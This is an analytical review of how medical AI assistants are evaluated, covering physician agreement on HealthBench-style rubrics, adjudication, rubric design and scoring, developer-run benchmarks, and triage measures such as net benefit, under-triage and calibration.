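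Physician agreement on the Japanese version of HealthBench falls between the levels in these two studies. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 consultations to Japanese medicine, and pairs of physicians judged whether an AI answer met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items, a rate similar to the original's. Kappa was higher, at 0.51, because the verdicts were more evenly divided between met and unmet. Some of the disagreement may have come from the criteria, which the physicians were still reviewing as they graded. The original HealthBench criteria included contradictions, such as awarding 7 points and deducting 10 for the same advice to stop a medication.

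Other studies show how far agreement depends on what the judges have to decide:

- In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026), two specialists marked diagnoses as correct or incorrect.
- In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), two experts scored answers to English and Polish vignettes out of 24.
- For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers with a reference answer in view.
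- In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians rated hospital discharge notes using a standard assessment tool.
- In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Kenyan family physicians rate advice to nurses on 11 qualities, from guideline alignment to likelihood of harm.

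| Study | What the judges decided | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Language-Specific Differences* | Score out of 24 | ICC 0.972 |
| *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* | Diagnosis correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.90 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Short answer correct or incorrect | Mean kappa 0.612 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Criterion met or unmet | Kappa 0.51 |
| Ferreira Santos and colleagues | Patient's risk category | Gwet's AC2 0.44 |
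| *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation* | Quality of a discharge note | Krippendorff's alpha 0.326 |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Eleven qualities, 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa −0.10 to 0.55 |

These coefficients correct for chance in different ways, so only large differences between them are informative. Agreement is highest when judges compare a diagnosis with a known answer or follow a detailed scoring scheme, and low when they rate overall quality. The kappa paradox probably lowers the Kenyan figures, since the models' average ratings were above 4 out of 5 on every quality. It also affects the results in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, which reports 98.2% exact agreement on its clinical ratings but a weighted kappa of 0.491, with a confidence interval that runs from just below 0 up to 1.

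### Adding judges

Averaging over more judges makes a score easier to reproduce. Reliability here means how closely one panel's averages would track those of another panel of the same size. If single judges agree at the HealthBench level of about 0.36, the Spearman–Brown formula from test design gives a reliability of 0.63 for the average of three judges, 0.74 for five and 0.85 for ten. Philipp and colleagues found a similar benefit in practice on 200 questions that all ten physicians marked. Pairs of physicians had a mean kappa of 0.612, but a single physician compared with the majority of the other nine had a kappa of 0.709.

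Ten judges per answer is too expensive for most evaluations, so it would help to predict which cases judges will disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do this using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler approach is to start with two judges and add a third when they disagree. Philipp and colleagues did this for another 3,600 questions, and the third physician settled 91.6% of the 2,770 answers that the first two had left unresolved. This figure doesn't show that the third physician was right, because a third yes-or-no vote always breaks a tie between two judges.

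It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reread slides with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Mixing some repeat cases into each judge's workload would measure this inconsistency with little extra work. Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of random inconsistency, but if physicians hold firm and opposing views, the average may match nobody's opinion.

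### What adjudication hides

Many teams settle disagreements by adjudication, and their rules affect the scores. In the Kenyan study, gaps of more than one point between two physicians went to a consensus meeting and, if that failed, to a third panel member. When the physicians differed by one point, the team kept the lower score, so inconsistent judging lowered the published average. For example, if one physician gave two answers 4 and 5 and the other gave them 5 and 4, each physician's average would be 4.5, but both answers would end up with a 4. In the English and Polish study, two experts gave different scores to 125 of 360 answers. A third expert decided only the 18 with the widest gaps, and the rest received the average of the two scores.

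Adjudicators also disagree with one another. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and had both annotators and GPT-5 check each section for factual errors. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 sections, and on nearly all of these the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Most sections went to one medical expert and one fact-checker who worked from published sources. Some went to a second medical expert or a second fact-checker as well. The medical experts disagreed with each other on 22 of 114 sections (19%), and the fact-checkers on 66 of 203 (33%). The rates would probably be lower on ordinary text, but adjudication is meant for contentious sections like these.

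The adjudicators first judged each section alone, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Some medical experts who had initially found no error then changed their minds. The comments may have pointed out real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive wrong comment could have the same effect. Discussion between judges carries a similar risk, especially when one of them is senior. GPT-5's score also depended on who adjudicated. It found 71% of the errors when medical experts had the final say, and 80% when fact-checkers did.

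Readers can't tell from adjudicated verdicts how far clinicians disagreed unless the team publishes the original votes. Adjudicated verdicts can also make individual clinicians look worse than they are. Hisada and colleagues report that all nine model judges they tried matched the adjudicated verdicts better than two physicians matched each other. But the physicians' figure includes both people's disagreements, which adjudication had removed from the reference used for the models. Philipp and colleagues make a fairer comparison, between each physician and the majority of the others.

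Adjudication also takes expensive physician time. Hisada and colleagues budgeted an hour of it per consultation, half for revising the case and half for two independent reviews. That hour did not include the meetings to settle disagreements.

### Fuller cases and published votes

Physicians disagree more when context is missing, so adding it might reduce disagreement. The evidence for this is indirect, because HealthBench compares different conversations. Nobody added the missing details to a case and had the same physicians grade it again. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that their uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would probably remain.

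Fuller cases can make it harder to test whether an assistant notices missing information. Real patients leave things out, and a good assistant should notice and ask. If the description of the invented man already lists his medicines, the evaluation can't test whether the assistant asks about them. An evaluator can avoid this by giving such facts only to the judges, along with a criterion that says which question the assistant should have asked.

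The remaining option is to report the disagreement. *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on how urgently patients need care, uses physician agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It scores models on whether they get the clear cases right and examines how well their answers to the ambiguous ones reflect the physicians' uncertainty. This distinguishes a model that makes a plain mistake from one that sides with a minority of physicians. The risk is treating clinicians' errors as legitimate opinions. The Portuguese clinicians who put patients in the wrong risk category, for example, were making errors rather than disputing the formula. Before treating a split as ambiguity, an evaluator should check whether a calculation, a guideline or a missing fact would settle it.

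Published vote counts should include abstentions. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the typical abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. They based the consensus only on the votes cast, so the verdicts on the hardest questions depend on fewer physicians.

Reporting the spread of judgments also requires enough judges per case. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have exactly two judges, and a one-to-one split could mean that physicians in general are evenly divided or that one of the two made a mistake. An evaluator who can't have ten judges mark every question can follow Philipp and colleagues, who had all ten mark a random 200 of their 3,800 questions and assigned two to each of the rest.

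## How clinicians and machine-learning researchers write the criteria together

Clinicians know which mistakes hurt patients, and machine-learning researchers know how to word a criterion so that many people, or a model judge, will apply it to thousands of answers in the same way. Medical accuracy and consistent judging conflict because good medical advice usually depends on the patient, and the more a criterion allows for that, the more room judges have to disagree.

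Clinicians and machine-learning researchers work through eight steps together, and they usually return to an earlier one if a pilot goes badly. The table shows a workable way to divide the decisions between them.

| Step | Clinicians decide | Researchers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Who will use the assistant, and for which patients | What information the assistant receives and what form its output takes |
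| Collect real failures | Which failures matter to a patient | How to sample failures so that the memorable ones don't crowd out the common ones |
| Draft criteria | What a good answer contains | Whether two strangers would mark the wording alike |
| Assign points | How serious each error or omission is | How the points combine into a score |
| Pilot on a sample | Whether the scores fit their own view of the answers | How many answers to mark, and from which systems |
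| Measure agreement | Whether a split comes from poor wording or a real medical dispute | Which coefficient to report, and how many judges it needs |
| Revise | Which exceptions to keep | Which criteria to split, merge or drop |
| Freeze | When new evidence makes a criterion wrong | How to number versions and rerun older systems |

### From intended use to first draft

For the invented 62-year-old with the suspected clot, clinicians and researchers could define the intended use narrowly, as "advising emergency doctors on breathless adults", or broadly, as "answering health questions". Clinicians have good reason to prefer the narrow definition, because a doctor with a scanner nearby needs different advice from a patient at home. The broad definition gives researchers more cases and a result that applies to more users.

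OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations involving both patients and health professionals. They cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and health care in poorer countries. The 262 physicians who worked on it had practised in 60 countries. Zheng and colleagues count 48,562 criteria written by these physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation.

A language model wrote most of those conversations from scenarios that physicians listed, rather than from recorded failures, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench. OpenAI filtered the results for relevance, realism and consistency before physicians wrote the rubrics. This method can supply any number of rare emergencies, but physicians can't list a scenario for a failure they haven't thought of, and *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that rubrics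 often miss errors their writers did not anticipate. OpenAI has since moved closer to collecting failures first. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes physicians reviewing more than 700,000 example responses for problems such as missing context or overconfidence, and turning that feedback into criteria.

Clinical language causes the most trouble during drafting. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that leaves the marker to work out what would satisfy it. For the invented man, a researcher might suggest "Recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries today, without waiting for a D-dimer result", which almost anyone can mark. A chest physician would object that a man with failing kidneys may be better off with a ventilation-perfusion scan, which avoids the contrast dye. The two might settle on "Recommends at least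 one of the following today: a CT scan of the lung arteries, or a ventilation-perfusion scan", which allows for the exception and can still be marked yes or no.

### Points and scores

In HealthBench, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes something the answer should not do, so an answer that meets it loses points. The score of one answer is:

score = (points of every criterion met, including negative ones) / (sum of all the positive points)

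The assistant's original answer for the invented man put pulmonary embolism first, but it made the scan depend on a D-dimer test and didn't ask about bleeding. Adding one negative criterion to his rubric gives this result:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts pulmonary embolism first | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Sends him straight to a scan | +5 | No | 0 |
| Asks about bleeding before giving an anticoagulant | +3 | No | 0 |
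| Treats a normal D-dimer as ruling out a clot | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 13, or −0.23. Without the negative criterion, the same answer scored 0.38.

Software differs in how it handles scores below zero. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, a single answer can score below zero, and only the average over all answers is limited to the range from 0 to 1. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) instead raise each negative score to zero before averaging. If one answer scored -0.24 and another scored 1, their average would be 0.38 by the first method and 0.50 by the second. Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct and report that its assistant, DR. INFO, scored 0.68 on the benchmark's hardest 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. They took the rival scores from published results. If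 OpenAI calculated those the way Inspect Evals does, some of DR. INFO's lead could come from the difference in method, because very poor answers are common on the hard set.

Clinicians and researchers also have to decide how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), which generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines, objects that humans assigned HealthBench's points without a transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. A case that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce shows how much these choices can affect an answer's score. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the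 user to emergency help at all.

DR. INFO's answer mentioned fluids but left out the call for help and the dose, so it scored −3 of 25 points, or −0.12. The same answer would have scored 0.68 with a call for help in its first sentence, and 0.28 with the call further down. The omission counts twice, once as a missed reward and once as a penalty. An emergency physician might defend that steep penalty, because the patient could bleed to death while the doctor reads about doses. The two-sentence limit, though, is there largely because a marker can count sentences. Double counting is also a flaw in the rubric for the invented man, where one bad decision about the D-dimer takes 13 points off the score. Researchers can spot such overlaps without medical training, but deciding whether to remove them takes clinical judgment about how much worse that error is than the others.

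### Piloting, revising and freezing

In a pilot, clinicians and researchers mark the same few dozen answers, preferably a mix of good, bad and borderline ones from several systems. If an answer that the clinicians consider dangerous scores 0.7, a criterion is missing or carries too few points. The researchers also check how well the markers agree on each criterion, because average agreement can be high even when one criterion out of eleven is too unclear to mark consistently.

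When physicians disagree about a criterion, researchers are tempted to drop it, and this often happens with criteria that call for clinical judgement. In Borgohain and Mariathas's HealthBench data, physicians disagreed most about whether an answer had sought missing context, splitting on 30.0% of those cases. Dropping such criteria would make the marking more consistent, but the evaluation could no longer show whether an assistant asks the invented man about his medicines. It makes sense to try rewording a criterion first, for example to "Asks whether he still takes the anticoagulant prescribed after his knee operation".

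Splitting a criterion into parts is another common revision. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested this on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of clinicians' questions. Many of the benchmark's criteria award their points if an answer does "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They divided each of these into separate criteria that shared the points equally, then had the same model regrade the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points out of 100, while splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 19. When they split every criterion of both kinds, six models' overall scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the models' ranking did not change.

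Splitting the scan criterion would be a mistake, because the invented man needs only one scan and an answer that correctly recommended only the CT would lose half the points. Splitting would improve a criterion such as "Asks about at least one of the following: recent bleeding, other blood thinners, kidney disease", because a careful doctor asks about all three. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a criterion's author may have meant "at least one" literally, and that clinicians would have to judge which scoring is better. So their advice to write bundled requirements as separate items goes too far when any one of the items would be enough.

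They also used language models to look for other faults in the rubrics. A majority of five models classed 55.9% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as aimed at the wrong thing or needlessly strict. This figure is weak evidence so far, because the five models barely agreed on which criteria were at fault (kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 for each type of fault) and no clinician checked their classifications.

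Freezing the rubric means nobody changes a criterion after seeing the final results. Clinicians may find this hard to accept when a new guideline appears the following month. The usual compromise is to publish a new version and rerun the older systems on it, since scores from different versions aren't comparable. Once the criteria are published, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Holding some cases back prevents this, but it keeps outside clinicians from checking those cases.

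### HealthBench Professional

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. Its 525 tasks cover questions about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. In each task, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, which then went through what OpenAI calls "multi-stage physician adjudication", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. Review by other physicians can keep one doctor's personal preference from becoming a criterion. This matters more here than in the original HealthBench because the 1,135 criteria average only about two per conversation, so a single odd criterion can decide half of a conversation's score.

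The scoring rule is the same as before, except that it also adjusts for response length. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark in a larger collection, reports this adjusted score on a scale from 0 to 100 and notes that length can influence automated marking.

OpenAI also made the test hard on purpose. About a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This makes differences between strong models easier to see, but a score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a model answers 60% of ordinary questions well.

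### When the developer sets the test

OpenAI launched the benchmark together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical work, and reported that the product beat physicians. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the product and 48.1 by itself. Physicians scored 43.7, although they answered tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, almost the same as the physicians. About 11 points of the product's 15-point lead over physicians therefore came with the clinical workspace.

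The way OpenAI chose the cases counts partly in its favour, because conversations picked for being ones that models handled badly should lower the models' scores rather than the physicians'. But OpenAI also chose the tasks and organised the work on the criteria, and it uses physicians' feedback both to write rubrics and to improve ChatGPT. Its models were therefore exposed to OpenAI's idea of a good answer far more than the physicians in the comparison were.

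For the original HealthBench, Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians writing without AI and 0.48 for physicians who could consult OpenAI's April 2025 models. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, so a doctor who replies in a few sentences loses many of those points even if everything in the reply is correct. The length adjustment in the newer benchmark should reduce this effect but may not remove it. Splitting the bundled criteria might also change the physicians' score, but Dixit and Hosseini regraded only models' answers.

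A different objection is that physician-written criteria could understate what a model can do. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard to recognise performance better than any expert's, and that evaluations should draw on real patients' outcomes after treatment. Under a rubric, an answer would indeed earn no extra credit for a better idea than the rubric's author had.

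Outside judges and outside cases can make an evaluation less circular, and Krithik Vishwanath's team added both under pressure from reviewers. The team had compared general-purpose models with commercial clinical tools, partly on HealthBench. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only model judge, and the systems tested included OpenAI's GPT-5. The published *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that one reviewer objected to the "epistemic circularity" of this design. The team then collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a GPT model during routine care. Twelve physicians rated six systems' answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

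Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, too close to rank, while the two clinical tools averaged 3.24 and 3.17. The main finding, that the general models outscored the clinical tools, therefore held on a test that no developer had written. GPT no longer came first, as it had in the original submission, but the team had also changed model versions in the meantime. The new test isn't perfectly neutral, since its questions came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT model. The reviewer still thought the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

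OpenAI has run a similar check on its claim about physicians. In June 2026 it reported that a separate panel had compared physicians' responses with its models' across 3,500 responses, and had rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion. A panel that reads whole answers avoids some of the quirks of rubrics. But OpenAI again chose the conversations and organised the panel, and its announcement does not report the panel's inter-rater agreement or whether the panel was blinded. These results are useful for tracking OpenAI's own models over time, but the comparison with doctors still needs a blinded study on cases chosen by another institution.

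### Yes/no questions instead of scales

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how researchers at Google looked for a way to get clinicians to agree that took fewer resources. They replaced rating scales with narrow yes/no questions. For the invented man, "How safe is the plan, from 1 to 5?" might become "Does it send him straight to a scan?" and "Does it ask about bleeding?" Raters agreed significantly more on the yes/no questions than on the scales, as measured by ICC.

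The change produced far more questions than people could reasonably answer. The team therefore had Gemini, Google's language model, read the user's question, the response and each criterion, and keep only the criteria that seemed relevant. Gemini's judgments of relevance matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Agreement was still as high as when the experts did the filtering, and the shortened set took about half as long to complete as the rating scales.

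The yes/no scores also responded more to changes in quality. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or severe obesity, the researchers generated one set of answers from each person's full health data. For a second set, they removed key test results and told the model not to use personal data. An automated rater using the yes/no questions consistently scored the second set lower, but its ratings on the scales were inconsistent. This was a fairly easy test, since an answer written without the data will fail any question about whether it used them.

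Gemini also has the response as input when it filters questions for relevance, so it could wrongly discard a question about bleeding because the response never mentions bleeding. Giving Gemini only the patient's question would avoid this. Metwally and McDuff also concede that a finer scale is sometimes useful, and their evidence comes only from metabolic health.

A Belgian project shows that yes/no questions don't guarantee agreement. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, describe a method that Ghent University Hospital developed with two other hospitals and two associations of general practitioners. GPT-4o's task was to summarise discharge letters rather than to diagnose, but the team followed most of the steps of joint criterion-writing unusually closely. At a workshop in October 2024, 26 participants worked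 out what a rating tool should look like from a physician's point of view. A data scientist and a physician tested the tool first, followed by five technical staff and three more physicians. After further trials and a demonstration for all raters, the team collected the raters' questions and circulated written answers.

Thirty-one clinicians then rated the same 30 summaries on 96 questions each. Sixty-one were about layout, such as whether a required section was present, and 33 were about content. A clinician who marked an item of content as wrong had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or invented, and highlight the passage. The other two questions asked for an overall rating and comments.

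Typical agreement was 96.8% on layout questions and 83.9% on content questions. It was lowest for medication, where the summaries also contained the most invented information. Despite all the preparation, the median kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.36. The ICC was 0.945, but Deschepper and colleagues attribute part of that to the many layout questions that nearly everyone answered "yes". Nearly two-thirds of the questions were about layout, which was easier to mark than content, but the clinicians' overall ratings were related to the content scores and not to the layout scores.

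The Ghent approach takes much more clinician time than Google's method, but it leaves a record of what was wrong and where. A hospital needs that record to fix a summarising tool, though a developer comparing dozens of model versions may reasonably prefer Google's short lists.

### The QUEST framework

Teams that don't want to start from nothing can use QUEST, the framework that Tam and colleagues drew from their literature review. The Ghent team planned its study with it. The name stands for the five groups into which Tam and colleagues sorted their 17 dimensions:

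- quality of information;
- understanding and reasoning;
- expression style and persona;
- safety and harm;
- trust and confidence.

QUEST also divides an evaluation into three phases. In the published version, the first is planning, which includes defining the model's goals, its tasks and the people who will use it or be affected by it. The second is implementation and adjudication, and the third is scoring and review.

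QUEST is a checklist of things to consider, and each team chooses its own specific criteria. In *Four general-purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons agreed on the criteria before scoring answers on 13 dimensions from 1 to 5. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries, the team chose seven dimensions. Both studies used QUEST, but their total scores aren't comparable.

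The knee surgeons averaged all 13 dimensions into a final score, which can hide a dangerous answer. An answer with the worst mark for harm and full marks on everything else would still average 4.7 out of 5. HealthBench's negative points prevent this, provided someone has written a negative criterion that covers the harm.

### Rubrics drafted by models

Writing a separate rubric for every case takes a lot of physician time, so several teams have had language models write them. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the open model Llama 3.3 in several roles. The system searches trusted medical websites, splits the results into single facts and works out what the user's question calls for, such as a request for missing details. It then drafts criteria worth −10 to +10 points and checks the draft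 against the facts for gaps. Producing a rubric this way takes about 43 seconds.

Chen and colleagues tested the drafts on 254 HealthBench conversations. They split the physicians' criteria into single requirements and had a model check how many of these each draft covered. Their system covered 50.2%, compared with 40.8% for a rubric GPT-4o wrote in one step and 4.2% for a generic rubric used for every case. On a Chinese benchmark, their system covered only 31.9%. Newer models would probably do better.

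It is hard to judge how bad 50% coverage is without knowing how much of one physician's rubric a second physician, working alone, would also write. Some of the uncovered half may be one physician's preferences, and some may be local knowledge or a sense of urgency that a website doesn't supply. The drafts did help a model judge tell a sound answer from a copy with one critical fact changed. The judge preferred the sound answer in 38.2% of pairs with the drafted rubric and 18.5% without a rubric, and most of the remaining pairs were ties.

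At this level, a model's rubric works better as a first draft for clinicians to edit than as a replacement for their own. Editing a draft risks automation bias, because a physician who reads ten plausible criteria may not notice that one about bleeding is missing. Clinicians can guard against this by writing down what matters most in the case before they open the draft.

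## Measures that reflect standards of care

After judges have marked thousands of answers, the evaluator has to summarize the marks in a figure that a hospital can act on. But no single measure covers everything doctors already expect of a test or a colleague: few dangerous misses, a tolerable number of false alarms, honesty about uncertainty, and advice that a competent peer would accept.

### Two assistants and 1,000 patients

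Accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary trip to hospital as equally bad, and when emergencies are rare, the score depends mostly on the people who don't have one. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to an assistant, and 20 of them have an emergency. Assistant A misses 10 of the emergencies and raises no false alarms, so it is right about 990 people and scores 99%. Assistant B misses only 1 but sends 99 people to hospital who didn't need to go, so it is right about 900 people and scores 90%. An assistant that told everyone to stay at home would miss all 20 emergencies and still score 98%.

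Four older measures, which doctors use for blood tests and scans, separate the two kinds of error.

| Measure | Meaning here | A | B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of emergencies recognised | 50% | 95% | False alarms |
| Specificity | Share of other patients not sent to hospital | 100% | 89.9% | Missed emergencies |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are real | 100% | 16.1% | Emergencies that raised no alarm |
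| Negative predictive value | Share of all-clears that are right | 99.0% | 99.9% | How bad the wrong ones are |

Predictive values also change with the setting. If B were used in an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 patients had an emergency, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would recognise 190 of them and raise about 81 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 70% instead of 16%. A positive predictive value measured in a hospital is therefore a poor guide to how often alarms will be correct for people asking from home.

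For ranked lists, the usual measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis appears among the first k entries. Under top-3 accuracy, an assistant would get full credit for listing the invented man's pulmonary embolism third, after pneumonia and heart attack, although a doctor who investigated the three in order could lose hours. It would get the same credit for recognising a cold, and its plan would not be assessed at all.

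### How many false alarms a miss is worth

Net benefit puts misses and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × (1 / w)

Here n is the number of patients, a true positive is a recognised emergency, a false positive is a false alarm, and w is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If w is 50, the two assistants score:

- A: 10/1,000 − 0 = 0.010
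- B: 19/1,000 − (99/1,000) × (1/50) = 0.017

B now scores higher. Its score equals that of an assistant that recognises 17 emergencies per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Sending all 1,000 patients to hospital would score only 0.0004, and sending none would score 0.

The result depends on w, so it matters who sets it. B recognises nine more emergencies than A but raises 99 more false alarms, or 11 for each extra emergency. A company selling A could make it score higher than B by choosing a w below 11, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to developers. The hospital or health service that will use the assistant should set w before it sees any results. It should consult patients, who are harmed by missed emergencies and make the unnecessary trips, and emergency staff, who know how those trips affect the rest of the queue. It may help to ask them how many people they would send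 to hospital to find one emergency. An answer of 51 sets w at 50, because 50 of those people would be false alarms.

Answers will differ from place to place, because a false alarm is harder on a family when the hospital is three hours away. In this example, B is the best choice for any w between 11 and 881, so people don't need to agree on exactly 50. Sending everyone would be better only if w were above 881. Publishing results for a range of w lets each hospital find the one for its own value.

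### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care. Advice about urgency usually has more than two levels, so the rates of these errors don't show how far off the advice was. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) therefore numbers four levels of urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's. The average of these differences can mislead because an error of one level too low cancels out an error of one level too high, so the study also reports the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

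Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, within days of its launch. Their widely reported study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as blood results, and made 16 versions of each of the resulting 60 vignettes. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned misleading reassurance or alarm, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. Three physicians set the correct triage level for each vignette, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

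In the clear-cut vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged people who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level, and sent none of them to an emergency department. A comment from a friend or relative rarely affected the advice in clear-cut cases, but in the borderline vignettes it raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%.

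The 52% under-triage rate comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma response, the tool identified a warning sign of failing breathing but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked.

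The answer format also affects the measured results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models. The original prompt required an answer of one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in three formats.

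| Patient's message | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured prompt | One letter, within a fixed template | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the model judges put those answers in the less urgent level. The under-triage count is partly an artefact of the scale, but some of these answers may still have been unsafe, because a few hours can matter in a worsening asthma attack. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't overturn the finding about that product, but they do make 52% a poor estimate for chatbots in general.

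Experts gave different practical advice based on the original study. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety specialist in San Francisco, wrote in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not currently use publicly available language models for triage. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the institution that ran the study, says the findings don't mean people should abandon AI health tools. An under-triage rate alone can't show which advice is better, because it doesn't measure what the same people would have done without the chatbot.

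Triage scores can also miss failures unrelated to urgency. One vignette described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. In every version, ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two levels the physicians had accepted as suitable. It displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, and both sets would get the same triage score.

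Newer chatbots still under-triage some patients, and the overall rate can understate how often this happens in high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 responses per chatbot to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each chatbot's 50 responses to high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively.

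### Whether stated confidence means anything

A doctor can tolerate a wrong suggestion more easily if the assistant warned that it was unsure. Calibration measures how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. But calibration isn't enough by itself. If an assistant gave each of the 1,000 patients described above a 2% chance of an emergency, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 20 of them have one, but it wouldn't help a doctor find those 20.

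The psychiatric triage study asked its 15 chatbots to rate their confidence along with their advice. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots under-triaged. A clinician who checked only the less confident answers would have caught none of those errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that a chatbot's stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it, so an evaluator should test the wording the finished product will use.

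### Weighting errors by harm

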